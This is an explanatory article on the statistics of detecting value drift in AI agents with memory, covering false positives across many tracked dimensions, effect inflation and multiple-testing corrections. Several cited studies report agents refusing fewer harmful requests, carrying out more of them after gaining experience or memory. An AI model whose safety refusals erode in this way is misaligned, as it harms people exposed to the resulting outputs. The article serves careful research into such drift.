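# Many tracked values, false drift and preregistration in studies of AI agents

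## What a value-drift study measures and what its tests can say

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks over many steps, often with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Many agents also keep a memory of past work, in the form of notes, summaries or records that the program stores outside the model and gives to it with each new task. The model stays the same, but its replies can change because the text it works from keeps changing. Value drift is a lasting change in the values an agent states or acts on, as it gathers memory or experience. It matters for safety because an agent that refused harmful requests when its developers tested it may stop refusing them after months of work.

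Detecting value drift is partly a statistical problem. Language models give varying answers to the same question even when they haven't changed, so researchers must tell a real change from ordinary variation. Researchers also tend to measure dozens of things at once, and the more they measure, the more likely it is that ordinary variation will look like a change in at least one of them.

### Comparing an agent with and without a history

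In the simplest design, researchers ask a model the same questions twice, with some activity in between. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, recorded a model's position on moral dilemmas and safety questions, had it debate the topic with another model, and then repeated the question. GPT-5's stated position shifted in 54.7% of cases. That figure includes any answers that would have changed on a second asking without the debate.

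Studies of stored experience come closer to value drift proper than studies of debate do, because memory persists after the session ends. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, let agents complete harmless tasks, condensed each task into a short entry in an external memory, and had the agent retrieve the three most relevant entries for each new task. They then gave the agents harmful requests. An agent running on GPT-4o carried out 37% of a set of harmful web-browsing tasks without memory and 51% with it.

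A before-and-after difference doesn't show what caused it, because memory also makes the prompt longer. Zhao and colleagues therefore replaced the retrieved entries with extra system instructions of equal length, and the figure for GPT-4o fell back to 38%. Another study, *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), audits how remembered facts about a user affect an agent. To control for the mere presence of a memory, it includes a placebo condition in which the agent remembers that the user keeps a houseplant on their desk.

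Controls can reverse how a result is interpreted. In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), one model tried to push another towards more extreme beliefs over 30 turns, while in the control condition a model discussed the same belief neutrally. Support for violent protest at first fell in both conditions. Only the comparison with the neutral conversation showed that persuasion had slightly raised support after about ten turns.

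The measurement must also leave the agent unchanged. If the questionnaire stays in the agent's history, the early test becomes part of the experience whose effects the late test is meant to detect. Seckin and colleagues gave their questionnaire every five turns and kept it out of the conversation history. For *ContextEcho*, a benchmark for long coding sessions, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) copied the session at a chosen point, asked the copy one question and then discarded it.

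### What the numbers look like

A dimension is one tracked quantity, and a battery is the full set of dimensions in a study. Drift researchers mostly use three kinds.

A value scale measures how strongly an agent endorses some value, such as tradition or social power. *ValueFlow* (Liu, Liu and Shen, 2026) used 56 values from the Schwartz Value Survey, a standard instrument in human psychology, with ten yes-or-no questions for each. A second language model graded every reply from 0 to 10, and the researchers reversed the grades on negatively worded questions, then averaged the grades for each value to get its score. An agent might score 6.8 on a value when new and 6.1 after a few hundred tasks. Questionnaires with fixed options don't need this grading step. For example, a prompt in *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) has the model rate short descriptions of people from 1 ("Not at all like me")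 to 6 ("Very much like me").

A persona trait describes manner or character. Ding and colleagues tracked how closely a coding assistant kept to its usual impersonal style, using 25 questions graded from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). When asked for its favourite programming language after a long stretch of meaningless filler text, the model said it had no preferences and scored 3. After a real coding session of the same length, it named Python and scored 0. The gap between the two conditions averaged 0.72 points across all the questions and twelve points in the session.

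A refusal category is a type of harmful request, and its score is the percentage of those requests that the agent declines. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested a coding agent on harmful programming requests before and after it had distilled strategies from three rounds of ordinary software work. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. The rate of successful attacks rose only to 20.6%, so about a quarter of the later attempts were neither refused nor successful. Researchers who report "safety" from such a test have to choose between the refusal rate and the attack success rate.

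### Why an unchanged agent gets different scores

Some of the variation comes from sampling. A language model picks each next word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, repeating each prompt with five random seeds. At temperature 1.0, between 12% and 24% of prompts received different labels (refusal, partial answer or compliance) across the five tries, depending on the model. Even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely word, 5% to 12% of prompts received different labels because of tiny numerical differences in the hardware and inconsistent grading. Larger models may be steadier. Averaging over many prompts cancels some of this variation, so a category's refusal rate varies less than individual replies do.

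The amount of noise can differ greatly between refusal categories in the same battery. In Llama 3.1 8B, one of the four models, Larsen classed 89% of copyright-related prompts as unstable, but none of the 15 self-harm prompts.

Changes in wording can also produce false drift. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, describes an experiment by Oh and Demberg in which relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of a model's moral preferences. *CAPE* (2025), a framework for testing personality, treats temperature, the instruction, the paraphrasing of items, and the order and wording of answer options as separate sources of inconsistency. If the late questionnaire differs from the early one in any of these respects, the scores may change for that reason alone.

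The choice of grader, usually another language model, also affects the results. When Larsen had two graders label the same Llama replies, the share of prompts that produced inconsistent decisions was 32% with one grader and 27.3% with the other. Researchers often measure agreement between graders with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.62 for Larsen's graders and 0.42 in a check by Ding and colleagues. A model provider can also update a model without announcing it between the early and the late test, which Lin lists among the threats to before-and-after studies. Such an update is worse than random noise because it can shift many scores at once in a consistent direction.

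Some scores are stable when a test is repeated, but they may still change as a conversation goes on. *PTCBENCH* (2026), which tests how settings and life events affect models' personality scores, reports a stable baseline over five neutral trials. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), 30% of the combinations of question and condition produced exactly the same score in all 50 independent runs. In the same study, however, the scores of four of the five models rose gradually over nine exchanges of neutral conversation.

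*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) recommends measuring how much a system's behaviour varies by running it repeatedly on one task with the same model version, tools and initial memory, then comparing later behaviour with that variation.

### Sixty dimensions and a hundred runs

A hypothetical study uses a battery of 60 dimensions: 20 value scales, 10 persona traits and 30 refusal categories. The researchers give the battery to 50 newly started agent runs and 50 runs that have each accumulated memory over 200 tasks. An agent run is one separately started agent with its own memory history. All 100 runs use the same model version, prompts and grader, and the researchers test both groups in the same week so that an update by the provider cannot affect only one group.

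Each run contributes one score per dimension, no matter how many replies the score is based on. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, advises researchers to choose the unit of analysis in advance, because replies from the same source are not independent evidence.

One dimension is the refusal of requests for help with malware, which the researchers test with 20 requests per run. Suppose the new runs refuse 90% of these requests on average and the runs with memory refuse 86%. Suppose also that the scores within each group have a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the group's average) of 10 percentage points.

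The null hypothesis of no drift is that memory makes no difference to the average: with unlimited runs in each group, the two averages would coincide. Two samples of 50 will almost never match exactly even then. The expected size of the chance gap between them, its standard error, is

10 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 2 percentage points.

The observed gap of 4 points is twice that. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the null hypothesis is true. Here it is about 0.048.

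The 4.8% figure is calculated by assuming that the agent is stable, so it is not the probability that the agent is stable. The probability of stability given the data also depends on how common drift is in dimensions of this sort, which nobody knows.

The significance level is the cut-off researchers set for the p-value, usually 0.05. A result with a p-value below it is called "significant", so the malware result just qualifies. A false positive is a significant result when the null hypothesis is true. If the test's assumptions hold, a level of 0.05 gives false positives in 5% of tests where the null hypothesis is true. In a drift study, a false positive amounts to false drift, meaning that researchers conclude the agent's underlying tendency has changed when it hasn't.

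Errors also go the other way. Power is the probability that a test comes out significant when there is a real change of a given size. To compare sizes across scales that run from 0 to 3, 1 to 7 or 0 to 100, researchers use a standardized effect size, most often Cohen's d:

d = (difference between the group averages) / (standard deviation within the groups).

For the malware requests, d = 4/10 = 0.4. With 50 runs per group and a significance level of 0.05, power is about 17% for a true effect of d = 0.2, 70% for 0.5 and 98% for 0.8. The test would therefore miss a small real drift (d = 0.2) about five times in six, so a non-significant result on one dimension is weak evidence that the dimension is stable.

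A study that reports standardized effects should also report the raw shifts, because d divides the shift by the standard deviation and so grows as the scores bunch together. A shift of 0.3 points gives a d of 0.6 if the standard deviation is 0.5, and a d of 3 if it is 0.1. *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* found that agents whose work was sent back repeatedly without explanation doubted the legitimacy of the system they worked in more than agents whose work was accepted quickly. The raw shifts were only 2% to 5% on a seven-point scale, but the largest standardized effect was d = −0.6, which is medium to large by the usual convention. Many language models answer questionnaires with very little spread, so a difference too small to matter in practice can be both statistically significant and "large".

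The test can also miss drift, because it compares averages and the 50 runs with memory, each with a different history, may drift in different directions. If a value scale rose by a point in half of them and fell by a point in the other half, every run would have drifted, but the average would not change and the test would most likely detect nothing. Detecting this drift would require comparing the spread of scores in the two groups.

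A significant difference also does not show what in the memory caused it. The hypothetical study would need a third group, given irrelevant text of the same length instead of the memories, to rule out the effect of a longer prompt.

### Why researchers track so many dimensions

Tracking sixty dimensions creates more chances for error, but nobody knows in advance where drift will appear. Liu and colleagues pushed a group of agents towards one extreme of a value, showed their answers to another agent, and measured how far that agent's score followed. For each point the group's average moved, the agent's score moved by 0.98 points on one value and 0.28 on another. Preserving one's public image was among the easily moved values, while true friendship was among those harder to move. The study concerns influence between agents, not memory, but it gives little reason to expect drift to be equal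 across all the values tracked.

In the overwork experiment, tedious revision changed the agents' attitudes, but unequal pay and a curt manager made no big difference, which the paper calls somewhat surprising. After the tedious work, Claude Sonnet 4.5 also became more favourable to redistribution and labour unions, while the GPT and Gemini models did not. A study with only one question, about unions, would therefore have found drift or missed it depending on the model it tested.

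A narrow study can also miss drift by using the wrong kind of measure. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models playing strongly marked personas described themselves almost identically at turns 6 and 18 of a conversation (a change of +0.20), while observers' ratings of how strongly the persona came through fell by 3.50. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) reports an average absolute correlation of only 0.11 between models' self-reported personality scores and traits derived from what the agents did. Geng and colleagues found a similar gap when GPT-5 did its own research on political topics, with its stated positions shifting by 1.7% and its choices of action by 9.9%. These gaps are a good reason to put questionnaires and harmful requests in the same battery.

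Tracking many values also takes little extra work. Anthropic's auditing tool Petri automatically runs conversations with a model and has a judge model score each transcript on multiple dimensions, so adding a dimension may require little more than another line in the judge's instructions.

Tracking 60 dimensions complicates the analysis because each dimension adds a test with its own p-value. A family is the set of tests over which researchers control an error rate. The hypothetical study could treat all 60 tests as one family, or it could treat the value scales, persona traits and refusal categories as three. A team that cares only about safety might defend a family of the 30 refusal categories. Under most statistical corrections for multiple testing, a result in a larger family needs a smaller p-value to count as significant. Whether the malware result, with a p-value of 0.048, is significant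 could therefore depend on the choice of family. This is one reason to fix that choice by preregistration, a time-stamped commitment made before the data exist.

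## How a stable agent comes to look as if it had drifted

The malware result in the hypothetical study was one of 60. Suppose memory makes no difference on any of the 60 dimensions. The study will still almost certainly produce some significant results, and all of them will be false drift.

### How false positives accumulate

At a significance level of 0.05, a test of one stable dimension avoids a false positive with probability 0.95. If the tests are independent, meaning that the result of one gives no information about the others, these probabilities multiply, and m tests all avoid a false positive with probability 0.95^m. The probability of at least one false positive is therefore

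1 − (1 − 0.05)^m.

If a stable agent is tested on 60 independent dimensions at the 5% significance level, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95.4%. Statisticians call this probability the familywise error rate. It rises quickly even with few tests. *When Null Hypothesis Significance Testing Is Unsuitable for Research* gives 9.75% for two tests, 22.6% for five and 40.1% for ten. The rate first exceeds 50% at fourteen tests.

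Each test contributes 0.05 to the expected number of false positives, so the total is 0.05m, which is 3 for the full battery. *Why, When and How to Adjust Your P Values?* makes the same calculation for 20 genes, one of which should appear significant by chance. With independent tests, about 5% of studies of a stable agent would find no significant dimensions and about 18% would find five or more. Correlation between dimensions changes these percentages but leaves the average at 3.

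The 95.4% figure matters most when one significant dimension is enough to claim drift. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) propose such a rule in *You've Changed* for detecting whether a provider has swapped the model behind a service. They compare many features of the generated text and conclude that the model has changed if any one differs significantly. Because running many tests makes a false conclusion likely, they hold each test to a stricter significance level than 0.05.

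Splitting the battery into families doesn't remove the problem. The 20 value scales have a 64% chance of at least one false positive, the 10 persona traits 40% and the 30 refusal categories 79%. The expected number of false positives across all three families is still 3.

More data doesn't remove false positives either. *Testing multiple statistical hypotheses resulted in spurious associations* (2006) looked for links between astrological signs and 223 common hospital diagnoses, using records of all 10.7 million adults in Ontario. Testing each of the 12 signs against each diagnosis would take 2,676 tests and produce about 134 false positives on average. That number would be the same with ten thousand people, because the false positive rate is fixed by the researchers' significance level and doesn't depend on sample size. A larger sample only makes the spurious associations weaker.

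In real studies, some of the tested effects are usually real, so the significant results are a mix of real effects and false positives. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (Gong and Wen, 2026) reports 60 tests of whether particular kinds of prompt edits went with better or worse performance on five types of task. Eleven had p-values below 0.05, and two remained significant after a correction for multiple testing. Chance alone would produce three results below 0.05 on average, so some of the eleven associations are probably real, but we can't tell which from the count alone.

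### Models, personas and time points multiply the tests

Most drift studies do more than measure one model twice. If the hypothetical team ran its battery on three models, gave each model two personas, and compared four later time points with the start, it would have 60 × 3 × 2 × 4 = 1,440 tests. Even with no drift, about 72 of them would be significant at the 5% level by chance.

Comparing every pair makes the problem worse. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out that comparing all pairs of K models takes K(K − 1)/2 tests. Five models make ten pairs, so a 60-dimension battery would need 600 tests to find which models differ. Likewise, a study with five measurement points needs four comparisons per dimension if it compares each later point with the first, and ten if it compares every pair of points.

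Summary scores add tests too. Liu and colleagues group their 56 values into 10 broader values and 4 higher-order dimensions. A drift study that tested all three levels would run 70 tests and, if nothing had changed, would produce 3.5 false positives on average. The broader scores are averages of the narrower ones, so chance changes in a few values can also shift the broader scores, which can look like confirmation.

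*The Influence of Lunar Phases on Complications in Cataract Surgery* shows how a striking contrast can come out of such a grid. The study divided patients by the zodiac sign the moon was in and by whether the moon was waxing or waning, which made 24 groups and 276 possible pairs. The groups with the most and fewest complications differed with a p-value of 0.029. After allowing for 276 comparisons, the paper required a p-value below 0.00018, and no contrast met it. The paper was right to count all 276 pairs even though it reported only a handful, because finding the highest and lowest groups requires comparing all the groups. Likewise, a researcher who plots 60 dimensions and tests only the one that moved most has in effect run 60 tests.

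### The most striking change is usually exaggerated

False drift is more of a problem because the dimension that attracts attention is the one with the largest change, and the largest of 60 chance changes is not small.

A z-score is a gap divided by its standard error, so the malware result had a z-score of 2. For a stable dimension the z-score approximately follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its size, ignoring the sign, is below x with probability 2Φ(x) − 1, where Φ(x) is the share of that distribution below x. For 60 independent dimensions, all of the sizes are below x with probability

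(2Φ(x) − 1)^60.

This equals one half when x is about 2.53. So in half of all studies of a stable agent, the largest z-score is above 2.53 and the smallest p-value is below about 0.011.

With 50 runs per group, multiplying a z-score by √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2 gives the standardized effect. The largest false drift is therefore typically d = 0.51, about half a standard deviation, which is conventionally called a medium effect. For a refusal category with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, that is a change of about 5 points. In eight out of ten studies, the largest false drift would be between about d = 0.42 and d = 0.63.

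| Independent tests, no real drift | Chance of at least one false positive | Expected false positives | Median largest z-score | The same as d, 50 runs per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40.1% | 0.5 | 1.83 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 64.2% | 1 | 2.12 | 0.42 |
| 30 | 78.5% | 1.5 | 2.28 | 0.46 |
| 60 | 95.4% | 3 | 2.53 | 0.51 |
| 180 | 99.99% | 9 | 2.89 | 0.58 |
| 1,440 | nearly 100% | 72 | 3.49 | 0.70 |

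The largest effect grows slowly with the number of tests and shrinks with the number of runs. With 200 runs per group instead of 50, the typical largest effect among 60 stable dimensions would be about 0.25. With 10 runs per group it would be above 1.1, which most readers would take for dramatic drift.

Selection also exaggerates changes that are real. van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, prove that estimates which pass a significance threshold overstate the size of the true effect on average, and that the relative exaggeration is worse when power is lower. The reason is that a small true effect reaches significance only when chance pushes the estimate upwards. Their formula gives the following averages for significant results with 50 runs per group:

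| True effect (d) | Average size of the significant estimates (d) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.81 |

A significant estimate of d = 0.5 is therefore about what one would expect from either a small real drift or no drift at all. Confidence intervals don't fix this. Van Zwet and Cator show that when power is below 50%, the usual 95% interval around a significant result contains the true value less than 95% of the time. For a true d of 0.2, coverage works out to about 84%. They also show that a stricter threshold increases the exaggeration among results that pass it, so researchers who correct for multiple testing should still expect their significant estimates to be too large.

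Evaluations that rank language models by noisy scores have the same problem. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated that selection inflates the top score on 14 benchmarks by between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points. As a check, they split each benchmark's tasks in half, chose the leader on one half and rescored it on the other. The leader's original score was off by 2.38 points on average.

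Repeated selection can inflate estimates further. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studies systems that repeatedly generate candidates and select among them using a set of test items. After 19 generations, the gain measured on those items exceeded the gain on 300 held-out items by 10.8 points when the selection set had 16 items, 6.1 points with 64 and 1.8 with 256. A drift researcher makes the same mistake by keeping only the dimensions that moved and reporting the size of those changes from the same runs, rather than measuring them in new runs to get an unbiased estimate.

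### Why total drift is never zero

Some researchers average the changes across the whole battery instead of picking out single dimensions. They use absolute changes, because with signed changes a rise on one value would cancel a fall on another. This avoids selection but introduces a different bias.

An absolute change can't be negative, so chance gaps in opposite directions no longer cancel. For a normally distributed difference with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the average absolute value is

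σ × √(2/π) ≈ 0.8σ.

Here σ is the standard error of the gap, which is 0.2 in standardized units with 50 runs per group. A stable agent should therefore show an average absolute change of about d = 0.16. Adding dimensions makes this score more precise but doesn't bring it closer to zero. With 60 independent dimensions, about 95% of studies would get a score between 0.13 and 0.19. So a team could repeat the study, get nearly the same "total drift", and take this as a successful replication.

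Real drift can also be hard to see in such a score. If 6 of the 60 dimensions really shifted by half a standard deviation and the rest did not change, the average absolute change would rise only from 0.16 to about 0.19.

Measures other than averages have this bias too. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent identical prompts to two models 20 or 30 times each and divided the number of distinct answers by the number of runs. At temperature 0, this "baseline behavioural drift" was 0.24 for GPT-4o mini and 0.09 for Llama 3.1 8B. At temperature 0.7, it was 0.99 for both. Even a model that gave the same answer in all 30 runs would score 1/30.

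Dividing each change by its own noise makes different measures comparable, but a stable model will still get a combined score above zero. *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment* (2026) measures how the choice of training data changes a model on eight axes, such as refusal and verbosity. It divides each change by the variation between random seeds, then combines the results as the square root of the sum of squares. If a single stable model differed from a precisely known baseline only by independent seed noise, this score would average about 2.7. The paper sensibly presents the signed changes alongside the total and tests each axis separately.

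A total drift score therefore needs a no-drift reference, the value expected if nothing had changed. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) built one in *The Moving Target*, which compared successive releases of four open model families on five tests of truthfulness, fairness and safety. The average absolute change between adjacent releases was 8.00 percentage points. To estimate how much change chance alone would produce, they pooled each family's results across releases, so that every release had the same underlying rate, and simulated new scores 5,000 times. The simulated change averaged 2.22 points, and 99.9% of simulations fell below 3.30.

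Fan and colleagues don't treat 3.30 as a significance threshold, because their simulation assumes the scores are independent, although they shared questions and prompts. Still, 8.00 is so far above 3.30 that chance is a poor explanation for the whole change. Subtracting 2.22 from 8.00 would overcorrect, because when a real change is much larger than the noise, chance raises the observed change about as often as it lowers it, and the bias almost disappears.

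For agents with memory, the reference should include the effects of memory as well as sampling noise. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) gives agents either biased or neutral memories and counts only the extra degradation in tool use under biased memories as drift. The hypothetical study could get a simpler reference by testing a second group of 50 new runs and calculating the total score between the two new groups. That score would measure how much apparent drift arises without memory.

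### Why a story told afterwards adds no evidence

Suppose the hypothetical study finds significant changes in three of its 60 dimensions: the agent endorses tradition less, uses more humour, and refuses fewer malware requests. A researcher could easily explain this by saying that an agent with a long record of independent work becomes less deferential. Had all three changes gone the other way, the explanation would have been that a long record of work makes an agent cautious and rule-bound. There are 34,220 ways to choose three dimensions from 60, and a resourceful researcher could explain changes in a great many of these combinations.

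An explanation for an agent's changes is evidence of drift only if researchers would have been less likely to find one for a stable agent. When researchers can explain almost any set of changes, they are about equally likely to find an explanation whether or not the agent drifted, so finding one shouldn't change anyone's confidence that it did.

Pavlidis, Jensen and colleagues (2012), in *A Critical Assessment of Storytelling*, tested this in genetics. Researchers who scan genomes for signs of natural selection often trust their results more when the genes they find make biological sense together. Pavlidis and colleagues simulated evolution without selection, ran the scans, and got many false positives. They could still build a sensible biological story from them.

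Language models have made it easy to write a theory for a result after it has been found. *Artificial Intelligence–Powered (Finance) Scholarship* (2026) describes a search through more than 30,000 possible predictors of stock returns, 95 of which passed strict statistical tests. For each of the 95, language models wrote several complete papers, each with a different theoretical justification and citations to support it. The predictors may well be real, but the different theories can't all be the reason they predict returns.

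Contrary evidence doesn't always make people give up a story either. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* notes that when the brain turns out not to be optimal in the way a theory proposed, researchers can often restore the theory by adding a trade-off with a competing goal. In a drift study, the agent that became "less deferential" might also refuse more requests for dangerous chemistry, which seems to conflict with a story about growing independence. Someone could easily reply that independence includes independent moral judgement.

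Some explanations deserve weight. Shao and colleagues had already found that a coding agent refused fewer harmful requests after gaining experience, so a fall in malware refusals is more believable than a fall in humour. But that support comes from the earlier experiment, so the team could have used it to name malware refusals before collecting the new data. An explanation that someone thinks of only afterwards is a hypothesis to test in the next set of runs.

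### A monitor with a twelve-standard-deviation alarm

The largest practical example of these problems comes from monitoring models themselves for changes. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider offers a particular model) from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They sent each endpoint the single letter "x" and recorded the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to the most likely first tokens (words or word fragments) of its reply. These log probabilities fluctuate even when the model is unchanged, partly because the same servers are processing other requests.

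For each endpoint, the researchers compared two adjacent windows of 24 responses. They averaged each token's log probability within each window, took the absolute difference between the two averages, and averaged these differences over tokens to get a score. Because the differences are absolute, the score stays above zero even when the endpoint hasn't changed. As a no-drift reference, they used the mean and standard deviation of the endpoint's last 100 scores. They flagged a change only when the score was at least 12 standard deviations above that mean and above 1.0.

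Chauvin and colleagues set a threshold of 12 standard deviations, whereas an ordinary test uses about two. They had no record of when providers had changed something, so they couldn't check which alarms were true. They chose the high threshold to avoid false alarms on endpoints that were always noisy, and also required a score above 1.0 to filter out small shifts.

The rule also needs to be strict because there are so many comparisons. The endpoints were observed for a total of 42.8 years, or about 375,000 hourly comparisons. A significance level of 0.05 would produce nearly 19,000 false alarms. If the scores were normally distributed, a threshold of three standard deviations would still produce about 500, while a threshold of five would probably produce none. But consecutive comparisons share almost all their responses, so the last 100 scores can vary much less than the endpoint really does,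 and absolute differences aren't normally distributed. A threshold well above five is therefore probably sensible.

With this rule, the researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. They asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius replied that they couldn't share details, and xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply. The strict threshold must miss many smaller changes, so the absence of alarms on OpenAI's 19 endpoints is weak evidence that nothing changed there.

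*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same team, monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days. It counted only persistent changes, in which the score stayed below a threshold for at least four days and then above it for at least four. It flagged eight endpoints. The provider of one confirmed in its public changelog that it had redirected requests to an entirely different model.

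Both monitors detect changes in models, not in values. Log probability tracking can't distinguish a new model version from new server hardware, and neither change necessarily affects what the model refuses or endorses. It would also miss value drift that comes from memory, because the prompt is only the letter "x" and contains none of the agent's notes. In a drift experiment, researchers could use it to check that the provider hadn't changed the model between the early and late tests.

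## Corrections that limit false claims of drift

A stable agent tested on 60 dimensions produces about three significant results at the 5% level, so researchers who want to claim drift need a stricter cut-off. The cut-off should be stricter for announcing that an agent has changed than for drawing up a shortlist for further study. A few false positives are acceptable on a shortlist, but an announcement could rest entirely on one.

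### Two error rates

Suppose R tests in a family come out significant and V of them are false positives. Researchers know R but not V. The familywise error rate is the probability that V is at least 1, so one false positive among twenty significant results counts the same as one false positive that is the only significant result. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) proposed a more lenient measure, the false discovery rate, which is the expected value of V/R, the share of significant results that are false. This share is defined as zero when no results are significant.

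The familywise error rate suits claims that a single false positive would invalidate. "This agent drifted somewhere" is one, if the evidence is whichever dimension came out significant. Benjamini and Hochberg give the example of a trial that compares several new treatments with a standard one to pick a single winner. The false discovery rate suits claims such as "these dimensions deserve follow-up". Their example is screening chemicals for possible drugs, where researchers want as many candidates as possible, but too many false leads would burden the next stage of testing.

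When nothing has drifted, the two rates are equal. Every significant result is then false, so V/R is 1 if there are any significant results and 0 if there are none, and its average is the probability of at least one false positive. A procedure that limits the false discovery rate to 5% therefore has at most a 5% chance of declaring drift in a completely stable agent. The rates differ when some drift is real, because one false positive among several true results counts fully towards the familywise rate but only fractionally towards the false discovery rate. A team that controls the false discovery rate can therefore still say that something changed, but if it wants to name the dimensions that changed with at most a 5% chance of wrongly naming any, it needs to control the familywise rate.

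### Three corrections on one list of p-values

Suppose another team repeats the hypothetical study with new runs. Of its 60 p-values, the smallest are 0.0004, 0.0011, 0.0027, 0.0030, 0.0048, 0.021 and 0.038, and the rest exceed 0.05. Without correction, seven dimensions are significant.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/60 = 0.00083. Only the p-value of 0.0004 is below this threshold. The correction works because the probability that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their probabilities. Each stable dimension has a 0.00083 chance of a false positive, so the chance of any false positive among 60 of them is at most 0.05. This holds even if the dimensions are correlated.

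Holm's method, from 1979, loosens the cut-off as it goes:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/60, the next with 0.05/59, the next with 0.05/58, and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its cut-off. Every p-value before it is significant.

Here 0.0004 passes, but 0.0011 is above 0.05/59 = 0.00085, so the procedure stops with one significant dimension.

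Holm's method keeps the chance of any false claim of drift to at most 5%. Suppose 50 of the 60 dimensions are stable. At most ten p-values, those from the drifting dimensions, can rank ahead of the smallest p-value from a stable dimension, so the cut-off for that p-value is at most 0.05/50. The chance that any of the 50 stable dimensions has a p-value that small is at most 50 × 0.05/50 = 5%. Holm's method needs no more assumptions than Bonferroni and never finds fewer significant results, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni except that it is easier to explain and plan with.

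The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest and number them.
2. Give the p-value at rank i a cut-off of 0.05 × i/60.
3. Find the highest rank whose p-value is at or below its own cut-off. That p-value and all smaller ones are significant.

| Rank | p-value | Holm cut-off | Benjamini-Hochberg cut-off | Significant under Holm | Significant under Benjamini-Hochberg |
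|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.00083 | 0.00083 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.0011 | 0.00085 | 0.00167 | no | yes |
| 3 | 0.0027 | 0.00086 | 0.00250 | no | yes |
| 4 | 0.0030 | 0.00088 | 0.00333 | no | yes |
| 5 | 0.0048 | 0.00089 | 0.00417 | no | no |
| 6 | 0.021 | 0.00091 | 0.00500 | no | no |
| 7 | 0.038 | 0.00093 | 0.00583 | no | no |

Four dimensions pass. One of them passes even though its p-value of 0.0027 is above its own cut-off of 0.0025, because the next p-value up, 0.0030, is below its cut-off of 0.0033. Someone who worked upwards from the smallest p-value and stopped at the first failure, as in Holm's method, would wrongly report two.

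This happens because the procedure estimates the share of results that are false positives. If every dimension with a p-value of 0.0027 or less counted as significant, 60 stable dimensions would produce 60 × 0.0027 = 0.162 false positives on average, which is 5.4% of the three results found. Raising the cut-off to 0.0030 increases the expected number of false positives to 0.18 but adds a fourth result, so the ratio falls to 4.5%. At 0.0048 it rises to 5.8%. Benjamini and Hochberg prove that their procedure is equivalent to choosing the cut-off that gives the most results while keeping this ratio at or below 5%. For the uncorrected list, the ratio is 3/7, or 43%.

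Software often reports adjusted p-values, which researchers compare directly with 0.05. For the p-value of 0.0011, the Bonferroni version is 60 × 0.0011 = 0.066, and the Benjamini-Hochberg version, often labelled q, is 0.033.

Whether a result passes the Benjamini-Hochberg correction depends partly on the other results. Benjamini and Hochberg reanalysed 15 outcomes from a trial of two heart attack treatments in 421 patients. Only three p-values, for bleeding and allergic reactions, met the Bonferroni cut-off of 0.0033. The difference in deaths had a p-value of 0.0095, which was the fourth smallest, so its Benjamini-Hochberg cut-off was 0.0133 and it became significant. If the three smaller p-values had been large, the difference in deaths would not have been significant, even with the same p-value.

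### What a 5% false discovery rate promises

A false discovery rate of 5% means that the share of false dimensions on the list averages 5% over many repetitions of the whole study, including those in which nothing is significant. The share on a particular list can be higher. The list above has four dimensions, so its false share can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%.

When an agent is completely stable and the tests are independent, Benjamini-Hochberg returns an empty list in 95% of studies, and each empty list counts as a false share of zero. In the other 5%, every dimension on the list is a false claim of drift. The false share therefore averages 5%, although no single list is 5% false. Benjamini and Hochberg point out that no procedure can control the false share in each individual list, or even its average over the non-empty lists, because that average is always 100% when no dimension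 has drifted.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) studied whether language models have consistent preferences. They built 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of a statement ordered from least to most desirable, and had models choose between these versions and 30 fixed comparison statements. For each ladder, they tested whether a version's position helped predict the model's choices. They then applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to each model's 100 p-values and explained that among the significant ladders "we expect at most 5% to be false discoveries on average".

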